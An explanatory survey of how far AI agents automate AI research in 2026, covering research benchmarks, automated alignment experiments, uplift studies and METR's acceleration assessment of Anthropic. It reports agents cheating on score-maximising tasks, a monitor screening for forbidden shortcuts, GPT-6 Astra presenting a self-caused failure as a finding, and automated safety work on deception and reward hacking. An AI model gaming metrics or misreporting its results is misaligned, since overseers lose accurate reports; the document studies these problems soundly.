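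The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

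The models also invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some adjusted a known recipe, some combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts, but none contained a new part. The humans' submissions contained no new parts either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. Of the humans' submissions, 72% combined known parts and only 8% changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to make invention worthwhile.

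The result is good news for the research intern. When a goal has a clear score, a company that might once have specified each experiment can let the agent plan a whole series. People still have to supply the goal and the score.

### Ten alignment failures

Working with Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a similar division of labour on AI safety in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They picked ten kinds of bad behaviour that have public benchmarks, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

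1. Other agents first wrote a survey of existing methods, which all five could read.
2. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
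5. The agents shared their results and started again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model from 50% to 90% closes 80% of the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once and maximised the geometric mean of the gaps closed, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

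The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a measure of success without doing what the user wants). All ten also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 methods and so partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks on general ability, which suggests that untested ideas are often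 poor, whether they come from people or AI.

More surprisingly, the agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. They could test an idea in half an hour, and after 150 attempts it matters little where the search began. If each test took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts, and starting from a good human idea would matter much more.

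In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents spent 800 hours trying to train a model without correct labels to perform as well as one trained with them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap for about $18,000. This problem also had a single number to maximise.

Agents told to maximise a score sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method so that random variation might raise its score. They removed these cases, and none affected the methods they reported. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, where models sometimes cheated blatantly and the researchers could not predict when. Even when the models did not cheat, the chosen metrics often failed to measure what the task was meant to achieve.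 Reading the long, jargon-filled logs also left the researchers with wrong impressions of what had happened.

These experiments make the intern look more capable, but they leave much of the difficult work to whoever writes the benchmarks. Someone has to notice a new kind of failure and find a way to measure it before agents can start to reduce it.

### Judging a proposal before anyone tries it

TASTE, a benchmark by Baig and colleagues, tests whether a model can pick which of two proposals for AI safety research a researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers in the field rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

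Other researchers' scores agreed with the answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was the best model at 60%, or about 55 of 92 pairs, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and chance could explain all of their results.

Part of the problem is a bias that better instructions might fix. Baig and colleagues generated each proposal in answer to a question and told the models not to judge proposals by how well they answered it, but the models still judged them that way. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

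Human judgments are an unreliable standard too. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. They had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading the text. Another 23% came from different expectations about how the world works, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and a short reading cannot settle those.

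The preferred proposal may also not be the better one, since nobody carried out the research. In 2025, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had researchers spend over a hundred hours each carrying out ideas from people or from language models. Reviewers had liked the models' ideas at the proposal stage, but once the work was done, the scores of those ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas. So expert opinion of a proposal is a weak guide to its value, and a model that disagreed with the experts in TASTE might sometimes have been right. But if the models had good judgement, they should still agree with confident experts more often than by chance.

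Poor judgment about what is worth researching hardly matters in an AI intern, because a person chooses the projects. It is a much bigger obstacle to building a Superhuman AI Researcher. OpenAI's 2028 goal, an automated AI researcher under human supervision, falls somewhere between the two. A company could reach that goal using models with poor judgment if supervisors chose among the models' proposals.

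### Ordinary research work at Epoch AI

Most research work is not a search for a higher score or a choice between two proposals. Epoch AI tested models on the sort of work its own staff do, such as planning a research project, running a pilot experiment, designing a graphic and drafting a short article. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague.

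Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements for Epoch's tasks on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task if a person had submitted it.

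GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank. Like Claude Fable 5.1's failure to repeat experiments in TasteVal, this was a mistake in interpreting a result. Without a score to check its work against, an agent can base a whole paper on such a mistake.

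Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in November either. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have fixed the problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from another Epoch test.

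Epoch is a small research group, and writing for the public makes up more of its work than of an AI company's. AI can already do some of its tasks, though. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. Two Claude models analysed a data centre to the standard Epoch expects of a contractor. If the intern's work resembles Epoch's, a person still has to check it closely enough to catch errors like the blank answers.

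### Why good experimenters can be poor judges

The agents did best when they got a score after every attempt. A bad idea then uses some computing but gives the agent information for its next attempt. A model judging a proposal gets no such feedback. It has to predict the result of months of work and how much that result would matter, and people may disagree about its importance even after the work is done.

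Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method and practice scores in four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5, a much weaker model, lost a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts had been able to see their scores, so it is unclear how much their performance would have dropped without them. The agents evidently kept some of their skill without being given a measure of success. They almost always built their own tests, and Claude Opus 5.0 often made good ones from public data.

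It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to choosing problems. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its researchers doubted that training on one hard-to-check benchmark would improve judgement in general, because models would probably already be much stronger if such training transferred well. The researcher thought that it might transfer better in future.

Uneven skill could be especially dangerous in safety research. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could lead a company to believe a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. Agents could produce much competent work on the failures that benchmarks measure, but the company would still need someone to judge whether those were the failures that mattered. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not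 extend to this kind of work.

Being able to predict an experiment's result without running it would help with both experiments and proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from its description and earlier results in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between assuming that the score won't change and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030, which is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months. These experiments ran on a single chip. Predicting the outcome of a project that takes months on thousands of chips is presumably harder, and a company has far fewer finished projects of that size for a model to learn from.

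## How much AI speeds up the people who use it

Benchmarks test AI agents alone, but in most research jobs a person sets the task, steps in when the agent goes wrong and decides what to do with the result. An agent can save that person time even if it often fails, or waste their time despite usually succeeding if its failures are hard to spot. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies workers' output on a given kind of task. With an uplift of 2, an engineer does two weeks' work in one. Published figures for technical workers in 2026 range from about 1.4 to more than 50, mainly because "output" can mean very different things.

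### Speed, value and volume

Volume is how much a person produces, such as the number of lines of code. Speed compares how long a set of tasks takes with and without AI. Value is how much the results are worth to the person's team. It is the hardest of the three to measure and matters most for the pace of research.

Different measures of AI's speed-up can give very different results for the same week's work. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week using AI to build a small website, which would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI gives no help with the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120) without AI, so the person worked 3.9 times as fast. If they normally write 500 lines of code a week and the website has another 4,500, the volume rose almost tenfold. But the project hardly needed the website, and nobody would have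 spent three weeks building it by hand, so the value of the week's work barely changed.

### A slowdown, then a trial that people avoided

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Without random assignment, developers would have used AI where it helped most, making it look more effective than it was. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's February 2026 update (METR, 2026). The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

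That result applies to the tools of early 2025, before agents such as Claude Code were widely used. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Those who returned | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
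| New recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, but the intervals are wide. The returning developers could truly be working anywhere from 0.9 to 1.6 times as fast.

METR thinks even these results are unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If this developer had one such task and eight others that take five hours each with or without AI, AI would cut the whole workload from 60 hours to 42, a speedup of 1.4, but a trial of only the other eight tasks would find no speedup.

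METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to record their time. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. METR concludes that the estimates are probably too low, but that the data are only very weak evidence of the size of the error. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and others in which it chooses the tasks. Any such trial needs people willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI gets more useful.

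### Asking people what they gain

Surveys avoid that difficulty, but they rely on people's ability to judge their own productivity. In spring 2026 METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. It asked about value in three ways. One question was how many people with the same skills but no AI the team would need to replace the respondent. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording. The median for speed was higher, at 3, which fits METR's expectation that people use AI for many tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

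Respondents put their uplift in March 2025 at about 1.3. Developers in METR's first trial, which was running at the time, worked at only 0.84 times their normal speed when using AI. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different people and were asked about value rather than speed. But if people still overrate AI by the same proportion, a reported uplift of 2 in March 2026 would mean an actual uplift of about 1.3.

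METR's own staff, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported lower gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the questions about value. METR was able to inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong views about AI.

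Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. *AI in Science*, a Google study (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week. For a 40-hour week, that is an uplift of about 1.2. Academics in *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), reported larger gains. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), the 251 who answered OpenAI's survey thought they completed research tasks almost twice as fast with AI, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% also said that having to check or correct the answers limited their value. These academics had chosen to join a research plan for ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on it than most.

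### Code, polls and automation at Anthropic

Researchers at Anthropic report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work such as unnecessary websites, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may still count it. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition. But its staff were using a stronger model than most of METR's respondents had, so their higher estimate may not be more exaggerated.

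In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. Neither figure measures how much Claude speeds engineers up. An engineer who spends as long directing and checking Claude as they once spent typing has gained no time, even if Claude writes every line. The extra code may also be less valuable than the rest. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of wages, because without Claude it would not have assigned anyone to the job.

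Anthropic also measures how often Claude completes a request without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, and the rate can also change when staff make different kinds of requests.

A newer index sorts Anthropic's research and development by level of automation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, much like level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The index weights tasks by human working time, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% took people no time and AI gave no help with the rest, Anthropic's uplift would be 1/0.74,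 or about 1.35. The true figure could be lower because people spend time supervising, or higher because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

### Running time and success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's figure for mid-August was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent achieves anything, so a slow agent accumulates more of them than a fast one doing the same job. The August figure could therefore mislead readers because, as Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, it may sound like three additional researchers.

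Other measures of use have risen even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Tokens are a poor measure of productivity, since by that measure the researcher would have done more than ten weeks of work at November's pace in each working day of June. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the total list price of the agents' work has recently doubled about every month. For the median researcher it reached $2,400 a day in October, perhaps partly because researchers had moved to more expensive models.

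EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The type of task mattered at least as much as its length, since agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models.

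OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. For example, if agents succeeded at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, raising the routine share of the work from 10% to 65% would raise the overall success rate from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But the agents also improved on benchmarks over the same months, so a change in tasks is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

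The time saved also depends on how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher spends half an hour on instructing and checking, then does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the researcher spends 2.8 hours on average (0.5 + 0.77 × 3), only slightly less than doing the whole task by hand. At 46% the average is 2.1 hours, an uplift of about 1.4. But if instructing and checking take a full hour, the uplift at 46% is only 1.15, and at 23% the agent slows the researcher down. The developers in METR's first trial may have lost time in a similar way.

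OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the uplift is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The uplift is lower if the last few people on a team contribute less than the first few. The choice was hypothetical, but the question was about value, and the implied uplift falls within the range from METR's survey. The 40% of headcount is far below the 100% of software engineers that a company with an Automated Coder would give up.

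Epoch AI analysed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each merged change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the core contributors' working days produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The share had been about 1% at the end of 2025, which is consistent with many programmers' view that the real change came that winter. Still, about three quarters of the days in 2026 produced less than 12 hours' worth of work. The estimates were noisy, with the highest typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

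### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

In September, OpenAI claimed to have met the goal it set the previous autumn of building an automated research intern. The claim is credible by the company's own definition, which only requires the system to be able to do some tasks of a few days and allows a person to help. People often helped even on tasks of four to eight hours.

A summary of Will Douglas Heaven's interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, describes a stricter version of the goal, a system that can independently tackle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's figures do not show that its agents can do this reliably. Even in October, the agents succeeded without help on only 35% of tasks that would take a person an afternoon or a whole working day.

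Neither OpenAI's September report nor the coverage of its November figures gives a success rate for longer tasks. As a rough guess, METR's logistic curve, drawn through 46% at about 2.8 hours and 35% at about 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale), falls to 17% at 24 hours, or three working days. An intern that finishes one in six three-day projects without help can be worth having if failed attempts waste little time or money, but it needs close supervision.

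OpenAI set and defined the goal and, as Fortune (2026) points out, judged the result by its own metrics. Outsiders cannot grade the same tasks. OpenAI has probably met the goal as it defined it, but has not shown that it met the stricter version.

### Why a 20-fold speedup can shrink to 1.9

Even a reliable intern would speed up only part of a researcher's job. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged, then

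overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes 20 times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.9 times faster. A 40-hour job with 20 hours of coding would then take 21 hours, with one hour for coding and 20 for everything else.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 3 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
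| 75% | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 6.9 | 10 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A company where coding is half the work could therefore reach Kokotajlo's 20-fold mark for an Automated Coder and still get less than twice as much done. Once AI is already very fast, increasing the share of work it can do matters far more than making it faster.

The formula also leaves out any new work that AI creates. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once engineers produced more code. If the 40-hour job now needs five extra hours of review, it takes 26 hours and the speedup falls to 1.5. Codreanu and colleagues found a similar problem among scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

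AI may gradually take over some of the remaining work. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models were more useful as a second opinion for a stuck researcher than as a replacement for one who was doing well.

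People inside OpenAI described a similar division of labour in interviews for its November report. They criticised the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Moving to the work AI does well

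A common reply to Amdahl's law is that people change their mix of work when coding takes less time, doing more coding and finding ways to need less of other kinds of work. OpenAI found that over a quarter of the work its business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, which few of them would have done before.

The reply is partly right. Suppose the researcher whose week was half coding now spends ten hours a week coding with AI and 30 on everything else. If AI makes coding 20 times faster, the coding would have taken 200 hours by hand, and the whole week's output would have taken 230 hours, or 5.75 times as long. The gain in value is probably between 1.9 and 5.75. It should be at least 1.9, because the researcher could have kept the old mix of work and presumably changed it for something better. It can't be more than 5.75, because someone with 230 hours and no AI could have produced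 the same things, or something more valuable.

So the gain can exceed 1.9, but people surveyed about how long this week's work would have taken by hand will give answers near the top of the range. The true gain depends on how well extra code can replace the work that AI does badly. Extra code for a website that nobody needs replaces none of that work, while quick tests replaced a good deal of judgement in Chen and colleagues' experiments on alignment failures.

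Agents can also ease bottlenecks outside coding. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents. One team ended its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. A survey of individual researchers could easily miss this gain, because part of it goes to the colleagues who used to answer their questions.

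Researchers can replace judgement with more experiments only if they have enough chips to run them. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly since then, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

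## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

Agents can make researchers much faster without making AI improve much faster, because progress also depends on having enough chips for experiments. Uplift describes the researchers' output. Acceleration is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than they did in an earlier reference period, and one measures it from the models themselves. A simple formula connects the two:

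pace of progress = √(labour × compute)

Labour is the effective amount of research work, including the work that AI adds, and compute is the computation available for experiments. Pace, labour and compute all equal 1 in the reference period. If compute stays fixed, reaching 1.7 times the reference pace takes 1.7² ≈ 2.9 times the labour, and doubling the pace takes four times the labour.

The square root assumes that labour and compute matter equally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. In it, Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight, using the formula labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. By either formula, a true fourfold gain would have at least doubled the pace. Greenblatt doubted this, and wanted answers from employees who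 understood exactly what each kind of uplift meant.

### One score from many benchmarks

Measuring acceleration requires a scale that covers several years of models. No single benchmark will do, because a test hard enough for the models of 2026 would have given those of 2023 a score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, from a curve like METR's:

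expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%.
- a is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability.

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score about 12%, and one with an ability of 160 should score about 88%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

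The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released about a year later, at 150, but this doesn't make GPT-5 15% more able, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. "Twice as fast" therefore means gaining twice as many points a year. A steady gain in points corresponds roughly to exponential growth in METR's time horizons. If the gain per year rose 1.9-fold, a seven-month doubling time would shrink to about 3.7 months.

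### The bend of 2024

A more flexible curve will fit past scores better whether or not progress has sped up, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

1. They fitted each curve to the early part of the data. For the ECI, this first part ended in June 2024.
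2. They used the curve to predict the scores of models released over the following six months, and measured the error.
3. They added the next model to the early data and repeated the process until they ran out of models.

Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier types, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. They scored higher from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier types. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI did not settle on a precise rate.

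WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on that kind of work. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

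Epoch AI's result also provides little evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development. The acceleration came in 2024, when coding agents were still poor, and a better training method adequately explains it.

Another weakness of industry-wide trends is that they can accelerate without any company speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found this in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased. Following one company and looking at what its researchers are doing helps show whether AI is accelerating AI research.

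### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI research and development had sped up at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed staff in about fifteen sessions. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The figures here come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

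Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, includes models it has not released, and Todd thinks it probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. A model's release date can come much later, after it has already been helping to build the next one. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

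METR compared growth in AECI since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic's models made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It is uncertain how far benchmark scores on such tasks reflect more general ability.

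The lowest figure in the second row, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration, so the result depends a good deal on how one analyses a small number of models. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so its trend could be the better guide.

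Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's internal data also count against the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after it. One could still argue for that view from the public models alone.

The apparent speed-up may combine a one-time jump with a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart with different trend lines, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep also fitted well. On this reading, the acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times. dprkay also suggests that the apparent trend may be partly noise, or that it may look straight because people keep designing new benchmarks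 around the latest models. This is hard to check because, according to METR, the best models were getting close to the top of many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called that judgement substantially uncertain. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which requires 2.9 times the labour under the simple formula.

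METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's contribution to faster progress must therefore come from helping people work faster.

METR saw figures for the compute used in different kinds of training and was confident that faster growth in compute, the obvious alternative explanation, had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic has been buying chips quickly, but it was already increasing its training compute during the earlier period. Steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute would accelerate progress only if it grew faster than before.

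Other explanations are harder to exclude. METR thought that factors other than AI probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025, and that AI accounted for more of the acceleration later. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, according to dprkay. One considered it the biggest factor, and the other one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic removed it from the published text.

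That was one of many redactions. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra writes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

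Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 because the chart is public, but they have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust.

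There are reasons to trust METR's judgement, and some reasons for caution. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

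METR thought the true acceleration could be higher or lower than its estimate. It would be higher if AI was closer to automating research than the evidence suggested, and lower if other factors had contributed more or the earlier period had been unusually slow.

### A later start or a new cause

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a strong objection based on the possibility of a slow earlier period, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread of short posts that began in 2024). According to nostalgebraist, the bend that Epoch AI found in 2024 was a bend in the trend for OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed much the same bend only in late 2025, when the slope roughly doubled and the line then stayed roughly straight.

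Each company has therefore roughly doubled its pace once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI's models were already improving at their faster rate for most of it, so any later increase would be smaller.

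METR partly allows for this, since it accepts that something other than AI probably helped in late 2025. The disagreement is over why the faster pace has continued. A new training method can keep producing gains for a long time, as OpenAI's did, so a straight line since October does not show that AI took over as the cause. The public evidence cannot distinguish the two explanations, though the redacted evidence might.

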